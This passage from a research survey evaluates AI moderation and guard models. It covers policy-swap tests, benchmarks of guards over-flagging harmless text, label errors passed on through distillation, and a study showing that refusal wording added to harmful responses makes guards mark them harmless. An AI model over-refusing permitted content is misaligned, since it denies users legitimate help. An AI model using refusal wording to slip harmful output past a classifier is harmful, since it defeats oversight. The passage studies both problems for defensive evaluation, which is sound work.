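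In the toxicity experiment, swapping the definition changed between 9% and 23% of labels, depending on the definition used. The definitions all described recognisable kinds of abuse and differed mainly in breadth. It may be easier for a model to apply a familiar definition more or less strictly than to reverse its labels for a whole subject, such as self-harm. The two studies used different models and content, so this is only a plausible explanation for the difference in their results.

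### Requiring both labels to be right

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to judge the same text under three criteria. Appearance covers offensive wording, intention covers an author's harmful aims, and demonstration covers usable instructions or details that someone could imitate. Asking how to kill someone and escape punishment violates the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because the question contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B labelled this example unsafe under both.

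The existing datasets had no separate labels for these criteria, so the team derived them. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For example, a text violates the intention criterion if it scores above 3 for both a harmful theme and approval of harm, and its approval score is more than 2 points higher than its score for neutral reporting.

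The most useful result comes from texts that violate only one of two criteria, with each text labelled once under each criterion. A model that ignores the criterion will give the same label both times and get no pairs right, while random guessing would get 25% right. On three of the four datasets, the models correctly labelled 22% to 53% of the pairs that separated intention from demonstration. GPT-5.2 did best, with 53% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

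Mistakes in the derived labels probably explain only part of this. Five people labelled a sample of 200 texts under the same criteria, and their majority vote matched the derived labels on 84% of texts for intention and 98% for demonstration. If the mismatches were independent, both derived labels would match the vote on about 82% of texts, well above the models' scores.

The fourth dataset, Toxic-Chat, produced the lowest published scores, 6% to 17%, but they are poor evidence because the dataset's figures are inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are possible only if the appearance and demonstration labels differ on more than 80% of texts, while Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the same texts are possible only if those labels match on more than a third.

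PolicyShiftBench, from *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to images. It uses 265 images and 28 policies, each of which combines a type of risk with a setting. An anatomical photograph, for example, might be acceptable under a policy for medical education but not under one for a family website. Of the 265 images, 262 appear both with policies that allow them and with policies that block them, for a total of 2,000 test items.

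The benchmark's Policy Shift Score (PSS) groups items with the same image and type of risk, then pairs those with opposite correct labels. A model earns credit for a pair only if it labels both items correctly:

PSS = average over groups of (pairs with both labels correct / all opposite-label pairs in the group)

The table shows averages over two halves of the benchmark. One half uses policies similar to those Song and colleagues used to train their own guard model, and the other uses new policies.

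| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard model, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its label correctly when the policy changes. F1 can miss this failure because a model can score well by flagging often. If half the items violate the policy, a model that blocks everything has an F1 of about 67 and a PSS of 0.

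PolicyShiftGuard-7B shows that training can correct much of the problem even in a small model. Its base model had a PSS of only 4.8. Song and colleagues trained that model on pairs in which the same image appeared with a policy that blocks it and with one that permits it. They penalized the model for failing to score the blocking policy higher, and without this penalty, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. *CoPE* (2025) describes a similar approach for text, in which contradictory policies give the same content different labels, so a model can succeed only by reading the policy.

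PolicyShiftGuard-7B labelled 70% of items correctly on the half of the benchmark with new policies, compared with 86% on the other half. People who judged the images without seeing the answers matched the benchmark's labels 88% to 90% of the time. Those labels come from applying fixed rules to image descriptions by three models, so errors in the descriptions may explain some of the disagreement.

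### Identifying every broken rule

A moderator often needs to know both whether an item is unsafe and which rule it breaks. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. At level 0, the rules are independent. Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions that can reverse the result of another rule. Level 2 keeps this structure but uses invented concepts and terms, so that a model can't rely on familiar categories of harm.

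The main score is the share of conversations for which a model names exactly the right set of broken rules. In the table, "implied accuracy per rule" is the accuracy *p* that would produce this score if *p* were the same for every rule and errors on different rules were independent. The chance of a perfect answer on K rules would then be *p*^K.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
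| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.5, exact matches | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, implied accuracy per rule | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, exact matches | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, implied accuracy per rule | 94% | 87% | 83% |

The longer list could account for all of GPT-5.5's drop from level 0 to level 1, so the drop may not reflect trouble with exceptions. The model's implied accuracy per rule falls only at level 2, where the error rate rises from about 4% to 6%. Unfamiliar concepts do make it less accurate, but by much less than the exact-match scores suggest.

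GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open guard model that accepts written policies, has a more serious problem. At level 2, its per-rule accuracy was only slightly above the roughly 79% that a model would get by never reporting a broken rule. At level 1, its exact matches rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the team asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant exceptions. A developer who labels with this kind of guard model could therefore gain a lot from splitting up the policy, but would need to run many more queries.

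Zhang, He and colleagues examined the errors and found that models often responded to a keyword without accounting for who had made a statement or whether the speaker had denied it. Some also applied an exception based on one seemingly relevant phrase, although the rest of the conversation ruled that exception out.

The reference labels limit how much the exact-match scores can show. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models decided which rules were broken. Domain experts agreed with the models on over 90% of a sample. With 33 rules per conversation, even a 2% error rate in the reference labels would cap a perfect model's exact-match score at about 51%.

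### Rewording a policy without changing it

A label may change because the prompt looks different, even if the rule is the same. The experiments that swapped definitions also changed the prompt's length, vocabulary and layout, so some of the label changes could be due to those differences rather than to the new definitions.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured this effect on records of AI agents' actions. They rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. Models sometimes give different labels even when the prompt is identical, so the team also repeated the original prompt and subtracted the rate at which labels changed between repeats.

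Three of the four small models changed labels significantly more often than the background rate. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had an effect of up to 9.1 percentage points, and restructuring the sentences had an effect of 10.4 points on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, showed no effect beyond its background rate, which was already 6.3%.

The team then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by prohibiting "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". Between 32% and 71% of labels changed, depending on the model. Of the 516 labels that changed across five models, all but one moved from unsafe to safe. According to Weng and colleagues' own figures, the models reacted several times more strongly to real policy changes than to changes in wording, although the team describes the two reactions as comparably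 strong. Wording effects would also be unlikely to push nearly every label in the same direction, so the models were clearly responding to the policy's leniency.

The models may not have changed the right labels, however. The source dataset has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the researchers chose their main sample so that the two labels differed for half the items. If the 200 items in this test had the same balance, about 100 labels should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 64, so DeepSeek seems to have changed too many labels and Claude too few. The comparison is rough because the researchers' two policies did not exactly match the dataset's standards.

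The order of the rules matters as well. Li and colleagues shuffled the rules in a policy, which should not affect any label. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode stayed at about 77%.

Average accuracy can hide such changes. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of a moderation policy and 2,115 playlist requests that moderators at a music platform had labelled. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different labels for some requests. Two prompts that are each wrong on 21% of requests could in principle lead to different labels on 42% of them, if they were never wrong on the same request.

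Stable labels are just as hard to interpret without a known answer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that most labels for moderated Bluesky posts stayed the same as the instructions became more detailed, and treats this as a sign that the approach is suitable. The models may have applied the policy correctly from the start, or they may have ignored the added detail. To tell which happened, researchers need items whose correct label is known to change. The dataset in *Case as Judge* (2026) has 10,000 such items among its 50,000 social media notes. When the policy changes, a model should change its labels on those 10,000 and keep its labels on the other 40,000.

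## Tests for over-flagging on harmless text

Swapping the policy shows whether a model applies the rules it receives. Over-flagging tests keep the policy fixed and use text that it allows but that resembles something it forbids. The resemblance can come from a trigger word with an innocent meaning, a mention of an identity group, a quotation of someone else's abuse, a crime in a story, or a slur that a group has reclaimed as a term of pride or friendship. Every item is harmless, so every flag is an error, and the share of items flagged is the model's over-flagging rate, or false-positive rate. These tests can't detect missed harm, so a model that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

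### XSTest and its successors

The usual starting point is XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", where "bomb" means "fail".

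Recent guard models do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that ARBITER, which writes out a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before choosing between them, flagged 12 of the 250 harmless prompts, or 4.8%. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models, and WildGuard had the highest F1 on XSTest, at 94.6 out of 100. An F1 that high means WildGuard flagged at most 23 of the 250 harmless prompts, or 9%.

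But WildGuard flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, a larger collection of machine-written prompts that only sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Its training data may have prepared it for XSTest in particular, since they include similar prompts written by GPT-4, like the one about smashing a ball in tennis. PHTest's prompts may also be harder. Its creators labelled some of them controversial, but Lek and colleagues left those out.

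### Rankings that depend on the test set

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The harmful prompts come from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, so most of the harmless prompts probably don't look harmful. Three language models supplied most of the reference labels by majority vote.

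The table compares false-positive rates on PHTest and TRACE. For user prompts, Wu and colleagues state an exact rate only for PolyGuard-8B. The other TRACE entries are limits on the rate, derived from each model's F1 and whether it made more false alarms than misses. The last column, from Lek and colleagues, averages F1 over six test sets that contain both harmful and harmless items.

| Guard model | Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | Harmless prompts flagged, TRACE | Average F1 on mixed sets |
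|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2% | – | 36 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3% | above 58% | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | below 31% | 78 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% | below 39% | 76 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% | above 45% | 75 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12% | – | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20% | – | 83 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23% | below 16% | 85 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 27% | – | 82 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72% | – | 70 |
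| PolyGuard 8B | – | 9% | – |

ShieldGemma 2B appears to raise far fewer false alarms than WildGuard on PHTest but far more in TRACE. Part of this reversal may be an artefact. The TRACE figures imply that ShieldGemma 2B flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, which is worse than guessing. Excessive caution would not produce that pattern. A more likely cause is how TRACE prompted the model or interpreted its output, because ShieldGemma needs a specific policy with each text and returns a probability rather than a verdict.

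ShieldGemma 27B has the lowest false-positive rate on PHTest, but its F1 of 36 on the mixed sets shows that it misses much of the harm. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, so some of its false alarms come from a setting that a developer could change. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, classifies text by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain it.

A developer also needs to test harmful texts that resemble the harmless ones, including fiction. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B passed sexually suggestive text because it treated the comic, fictional framing as a sign that the text was harmless. This tendency would raise a model's score on a test made up only of harmless stories.

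PolyGuard's 9% error rate could also matter more on a live service than WildGuard's 23%. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts resemble harm as closely as PHTest's do. WildGuard's errors on those prompts would affect only about 0.5% of harmless traffic, whereas PolyGuard's rate applies to much more ordinary conversation. If 1% of all prompts were harmful and PolyGuard performed as it did in TRACE, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

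### What sets off a false alarm

Lek and colleagues also used NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. The set has 113 prompts with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 2 prompts with one trigger word, 6 with two and 12 with three. Qwen3Guard's errors rose from 0 to 4 and WildGuard's from 1 to 3, but these increases are small enough to be due to chance. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard made no errors.

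In another experiment, the team showed guard models each XSTest prompt a tenth at a time and recorded the estimated probability that it was unsafe. The estimates often jumped from low to nearly certain when a short fragment appeared. A jump can be reasonable, since "How do I kill" is alarming until "a Python process" follows, but the estimate should then fall. The team found clearer evidence of a problem when it reworded a request for credit card details in several ways. Moving that phrase to another place in the prompt could reverse the verdict, although the request stayed the same.

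Models can also give context too much weight. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 harmless responses with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one, and asked the guard models to judge only the response. With the harmful prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

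### Topics that models associate with toxicity

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o about 78,000 online comments that human annotators had not marked as toxic, offensive or hateful. Roughly half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. However, comments without such terms outnumbered those with them by more than five to one, so GPT-4o was still about five times as likely to wrongly flag a comment that contained one.

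The team then looked for topics that might explain the other half. They worked with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which newer models have since replaced, and with comments of fewer than ten words. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, called "Yes you are." toxic. Asking a model why it had flagged a comment produced only stock phrases about belittling people. So the team asked it to imagine who would write the comment and in what situation. They extracted 17 common topics from these scenarios, added 8 on race, gender and politics, and measured whether each topic was closer in meaning to the scenario or to the original comment:

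gap = similarity(topic, scenario) − similarity(topic, comment)

amplification = share of comments with a positive gap − share with a negative gap

contrast = amplification in false alarms − amplification in correctly passed comments

Suppose a model's scenarios are more political than the comments in 70% of its false alarms and less political in 30%, so amplification is 0.4. If the split is 55% to 45% among the comments it correctly passed, amplification is 0.1 for those comments and the contrast is 0.3. A positive contrast means that the model's scenarios add politics more for false alarms than for correctly passed comments.

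Debate, conspiracy and politics had some of the highest contrasts in all three models. Education had a negative contrast, and the contrasts for racial topics were mostly close to zero. GPT-4 Turbo raised fewer false alarms than the other two models, but its false alarms were more strongly tied to particular topics than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

These contrasts don't show that the topic caused the flag. The comments that a model wrongly flags may be more argumentative than those it passes, and argumentative comments may well come from political discussions. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test in which they put a phrase such as "In a discussion about politics" before each of 5,000 harmless comments and compared the false-positive rate with the rate after a neutral phrase. The table shows the change in percentage points.

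| Phrase mentions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Workplace | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Democrats | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Republicans | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 |

The effects mostly run in the direction the associations predict, but they are small. The largest is equivalent to 58 more flags among 5,000 comments. Either the topic has little influence on the label, or a short introductory phrase does little to change the context the model infers. The human annotators saw the comments without these phrases and might have judged a few differently in a political argument. The team suggests that unbalanced training text and safety training may have created the associations, but tested neither idea.

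### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Over-flagging of reclaimed slurs is harder to test because people disagree about which uses are harmless. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay people and the b-word for women. Six to nine members of the group targeted by the slur labelled each post. They had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group and say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither.

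Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used these posts to audit eight systems. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) and four were built for moderation. They also included Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that is being retired. They counted pride and camaraderie as reclaimed and "neither" as derogatory, and took the majority vote. About 59% of the posts were labeled reclaimed.

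| Moderation system | Policy on hate | Result on reclaimed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Forbids demeaning or dehumanizing people for personal characteristics | Often flagged, especially for the n-word and f-word |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Forbids racial slurs by name but allows positive references to a group | Over-flagged; improved after an exception was added |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | Forbids expressing, inciting or promoting hate; gives a score with no fixed cut-off | Often high scores for hate and harassment |
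| WildGuard 7B | Lists hate speech as a category without defining it | All flagged |

Llama Guard 3's labels seem to contradict its policy, since a friendly use of a slur within a group doesn't demean anyone. ShieldGemma's policy could support either answer. WildGuard also flagged nearly all the derogatory posts, so it barely distinguished between the two uses. Its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

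Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas with the majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Neither the general-purpose models nor the moderation systems were consistently better. Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, where the best kappa was 0.04, from Llama-3.1-8B. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed by Black communities.

The human labels are too inconsistent to support that comparison. Annotators judged whether each use was reclaimed, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If annotators agree no more often than chance, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and even a model that understood the posts perfectly could have a kappa near zero.

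The labels also depend on who wrote the post. When annotators assumed nothing about the author, 58.5% of their answers called the slur derogatory. When they assumed the author belonged to the group, the majority vote labeled 59% of the same posts as reclaimed, so many posts must have received both labels. Perspective API's scores for the n-word differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of annotators who would want the post reported if a group member wrote it, but by only 0.14 if an outsider did. A system given only the text often can't determine whether the author belongs to the group.

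Other cases are more clearly errors. Perspective API gave a high score to a post about smoking that used the British slang word for cigarettes, and to one that mocked people who use slurs by imitating them. Most annotators would not have reported either post.

### Whether adding policy text helped

Chance and Chang reran the general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but fell for Llama-3.1-8B and WildLlama. The new instructions also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the group. The original instructions did not, so this change may explain some of the gains.

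When the researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Greater leniency alone could explain this increase, since a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would score 0.74. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform drop that did not help the model tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. That fits the n-word, where the drops were 0.15 and 0.13, and the b-word, where derogatory posts had the larger drop. The overall averages imply that the exception worked better on the f-word, lowering the estimates mainly for reclaimed posts. The added text helped ShieldGemma pass more allowed posts but made it more likely to miss abuse. Longer policies don't reliably reduce over-flagging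 either, because small models can over-flag when given too many rules.

### Overlooked context, learned caution or a stricter policy

A model may flag the post about cigarettes because it misses the context and classifies the word as a slur. It may identify the meaning correctly but flag the post anyway, because safety training made it more likely to flag text containing that word. Or it may be applying a policy that bans the word in every sense, as the policy of a children's game might, in which case the flag is correct and the test should not count it as an error.

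Researchers could test whether the model overlooked context by making the post's meaning progressively clearer, for example by adding that the writer has just bought a packet and a lighter. If the flag disappears, the model had probably misread the post. They could also ask the model what the word refers to. If it answers "cigarettes" but still flags the post, that would suggest the flag comes from caution or policy, although a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its label.

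Renaming the classes can show whether learned caution is causing a model to over-flag. Alloula and colleagues found that models followed unusual definitions much better when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". If the same change removed false alarms on a look-alike set, the model must have been able to classify the text correctly.

Comparing a guard model with the model it was built from would show what moderation training added. In the slur audit, ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, and Llama Guard 3 performed almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B, so neither pair suggests that moderation training increases over-flagging. The audit also compared WildGuard with WildLlama, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moderation training, because Wu and colleagues list a Mistral model as WildGuard's base. Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B had also had safety training, so a cleaner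 test would use versions from before that training. Testing whether WildGuard's caution came from GPT-4's labels would require training guard models on different labels.

To check whether a guard model's flags reflect a stricter policy, people who know that policy should relabel the test items under it. In one TRACE example, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B flagged a general question about investment products as a request for unqualified financial advice. Wu and colleagues call this over-refusal, but a company that bans automated financial guidance might want the flag. People can't relabel reclaimed slurs under WildGuard's policy, because its hate speech category has no definition.

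## Which label errors pass into the trained guard model

A guard model learns patterns that fit most of its training examples. It therefore picks up consistent labelling mistakes, while scattered ones tend to cancel out. A test on harmless text can show that the model over-flags, but not whether it learned to do so from its training labels.

### Random and consistent errors

Suppose that a share *h* of the training examples of some kind, such as questions about picking locks, is harmful under the written policy. The labelling model flips each label with probability *e*, whatever the example says. The share that ends up with a harmful label is

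P(labelled harmful) = h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e = e + (1 − 2e)h

If *e* is 0.2, a kind of question that is 90% harmful gets 74% harmful labels, and one that is 10% harmful gets 26%. A kind that is half harmful stays at 50%. As long as *e* is below one half, mostly harmful content still gets mostly harmful labels, so the best decision boundary for the guard model does not move. But the labels are less clear-cut, so the guard model needs more examples to find the boundary.

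Suppose the training set contains several near-identical harmful requests and the guard model learns their majority label. If errors are random and affect 20% of labels, the majority of five labels is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 only about 0.04% of the time. But if the labelling model gets this kind of request wrong 80% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 94% of the time and the majority of 25 is wrong 99.96% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same model then makes the guard model more likely to learn the error.

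Error rates below one half can also do damage if most of the errors are in one direction. For example, if a labelling model misses 40% of harmful examples and never flags harmless ones, a kind of content that is 80% harmful gets only 48% harmful labels. The guard model then learns to pass that kind of content.

Language models seldom make mistakes at random. An error rate of 20% on hate speech could mean that a labelling model misses every sarcastic post and labels all the others correctly. A guard model trained on these labels can learn to allow sarcastic hate speech if it can recognise sarcasm. Overall agreement figures don't distinguish this case from scattered mistakes.

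### A perfect score against the wrong labels

Developers can overlook an inherited error if the same model labels both the training set and the test set. Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, and people judge 100 of them harmful, 70 for open threats and 30 for veiled ones. The labelling model labels the open threats harmful and everything else safe, including the veiled threats. Guard A has learned to label posts the same way. Guard B also flags 20 of the veiled threats, and neither guard flags a harmless post.

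| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the labelling model | 100% | 98% |
| F1 against the labelling model's labels | 100 | 87.5 |
| Harmful posts missed, by human labels | 30% | 10% |
| F1 against human labels | 82.4 | 94.7 |

Guard A has a perfect score against the model-written labels even though it misses 30% of what people call harmful. A developer choosing between the two guards would wrongly pick Guard A, because Guard B's 20 extra catches count as false alarms under those labels.

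### Llama Guard 3 as a teacher

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the output of a larger teacher, but kept the teacher's labels out of their test set. The teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The students ranged from a simple word-counting classifier to a language model with half a billion parameters.

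The test set has 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. The team converted the source benchmarks' categories into labels for the harmful prompts, and nobody has compared the converted labels with human judgments. The team also used this test set to choose the teacher, which may slightly favour Llama Guard 3.

The table shows F1 by category on a subset of 1,176 harmful prompts. The last column gives scores for a smaller version of Llama Guard 3, which supplied only about 140 of the training labels.

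| Category | Teacher | Qwen2.5-0.5B student | DistilBERT student | Llama Guard 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Self-harm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Harmful advice | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Sensitive information | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

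The students do worst in the categories where the teacher does worst, as we would expect if they inherited its errors. But those categories may be harder, or the converted labels may be less accurate there. The smaller Llama Guard also does poorly in similar categories, though this may be because it comes from the same developer.

Student models of very different sizes all failed on harmful advice, but they all learned from the same teacher, so they would share its failure whatever the cause. Their shared failure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the explanation given by Cruz Filho and colleagues, who blame the category's definition.

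The team compared the labels from the teacher model, Llama Guard 3, with what the sources were known to contain and found two kinds of repeated error. The model often failed to flag sensitive information in a collection of synthetic personal data, so the team added that label to all 1,711 examples. It also labelled as safe some prompts from two collections that contain only harmful prompts. The team relabelled about 150 of these and dropped 90.

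In a test on one small student model, these corrections made no clear difference to the overall scores. They affected less than 3% of the training examples, so a large effect was unlikely. Scores for sensitive information with and without the corrections would be more informative, but the published comparison gives separate scores only for self-harm.

Students can also make errors that their teacher does not. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts, while the word-counting student flagged 25.2% and MiniLM, a small text encoder, flagged 20.7%. The Qwen student learned from the same labels and flagged only 3.8%, so the other two students' extra false alarms are more likely to come from their limited ability to interpret prompts that only look dangerous than from the labels.

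DistilBERT caught 77% of the harmful prompts, compared with 74% for the teacher, so the teacher's performance isn't a strict ceiling, although the team describes it as one. DistilBERT also raised about twice as many false alarms, so it may only have had a lower threshold for flagging.

The teacher missed 1,520 harmful prompts and the Qwen student missed 1,683. Comparing their errors prompt by prompt would be more informative than these totals because it would show how many misses they share. They would share about 444 if their errors were unrelated, and all 1,520 if the student had learned every one of the teacher's misses. An overlap well above 444 could mean that the student learned the teacher's errors, or that some prompts are hard for any model.

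### What would prove inheritance

A convincing experiment would train copies of the same starting model on the same examples, giving each copy labels from a different labelling model. It would then test the resulting guards on items that people had labelled under the written policy, with enough items in each category to compare errors.

The most useful test items are those on which two labelling models, A and B, disagree. With only two possible labels, one of them must be wrong. Consider the items that A gets wrong and B gets right:

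inherited error = share that guard A gets wrong − share that guard B gets wrong

Suppose guard A is wrong on 120 of 200 such items and guard B is wrong on 40. The inherited error is then 40 percentage points (60% − 20%), with a margin of error of about 9 points. Difficulty alone can't explain the gap because both guards were tested on the same items. The researchers would also check the reverse case, where B is wrong and A is right, in case guard A is simply worse. Training several copies with each set of labels would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

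Labelling models disagree often enough to make this practical. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of BeaverTails items, even when both models came from the same family. If each model were right on half of the disputed items, 400 disputed items would include 200 of each type. The two models would have to label about 2,000 to 4,000 items to find those 400, but people would need to label only the disputed ones.

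No published study seems to combine all these features. Ferrao and colleagues held the prompts fixed but compared the original labels with human ones, instead of comparing two models' labels with each other. Krause and Chang compared crowd labels with expert ones in their work on advertisements.

*DT-Guard* (2026) describes a training set built from 1.9 million existing examples. Its developers had the language model GLM-5.1 relabel them, compared the new labels with the originals, and then held rounds of voting and expert checks. Training one guard model on the original labels and another on GLM-5.1's labels, then testing both against human labels, would show which of GLM-5.1's errors pass into a guard model.

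### Correct labels that teach the wrong rule

A guard model can also learn a consistent error from labels that are all correct, if the training set leaves out an important kind of example. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found such a gap in two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. They counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts:

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
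|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A plain refusal is harmless, so the labels in the first row may well be right. But a response can contain both refusal wording and harmful content, and the training sets have almost no examples of this. A guard model that checked only whether a response refused would match 89% of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

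Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers generate the responses. Safety-trained models usually supply the harmless ones, mostly by refusing, and models without safety training supply the harmful ones. Relabelling existing examples would not fill the gap, because developers would first have to create examples of the missing combination.

The team tested nine guard models from six families. Three were trained on the audited datasets: WildGuard and two sizes of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Two Nemotron guards were trained on data from Aegis 2.0. The other four were two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public.

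The researchers added refusal wording to harmful responses without removing the harmful content, and counted how often a guard changed its verdict to harmless. For comparison, they also added unrelated or neutral sentences. For the three guards with audited training data, refusal wording changed the verdict at least 10 percentage points more often than neutral sentences did. For the two Nemotron guards, the difference was at most 1.4 points. The Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models were also susceptible to refusal wording, to varying degrees, and the smaller model in a family was generally more susceptible.

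This pattern fits the audit, but it doesn't prove that the gap in the data caused the weakness, because the guards also differ in their starting models and training methods. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which explain a danger or suggest an alternative. These may have taught the Nemotron guards that safe responses don't always contain refusal wording, but they don't supply the missing combination either. Training the same model on WildGuardMix with and without examples of that combination would test the explanation directly.

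To correct the mistake without retraining, the team searched seven of the guards for components that contribute to it. They used up to 300 examples in which refusal wording had changed the verdict, along with 150 ordinary ones, to learn which components to switch off. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered, depending on the guard.

The average share of harmful responses that went undetected because of refusal wording fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuardMix's test set and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, which the team had not used for the repair. F1 for recognising genuine refusals changed by no more than about two points.

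Feng and colleagues also report that average F1 on unaltered responses in WildGuardMix's test set fell only from 75.3 to 75.0. But the published F1 and recall imply that all seven guards flagged more of the 1,406 harmless responses after the repair. False alarms rose from about 79 to 168 for Llama Guard 3 1B, and from about 37 to 90 for the 8B version. The repair seems to have made these two guards stricter in general, which suits some policies better than others.

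### Training data written from a policy

Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related content take their labels from a written policy, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one version that covers chemical weapons. Its policy lists harmful topics along with many harmless ones, such as the chemistry of cooking or storing household chemicals safely.

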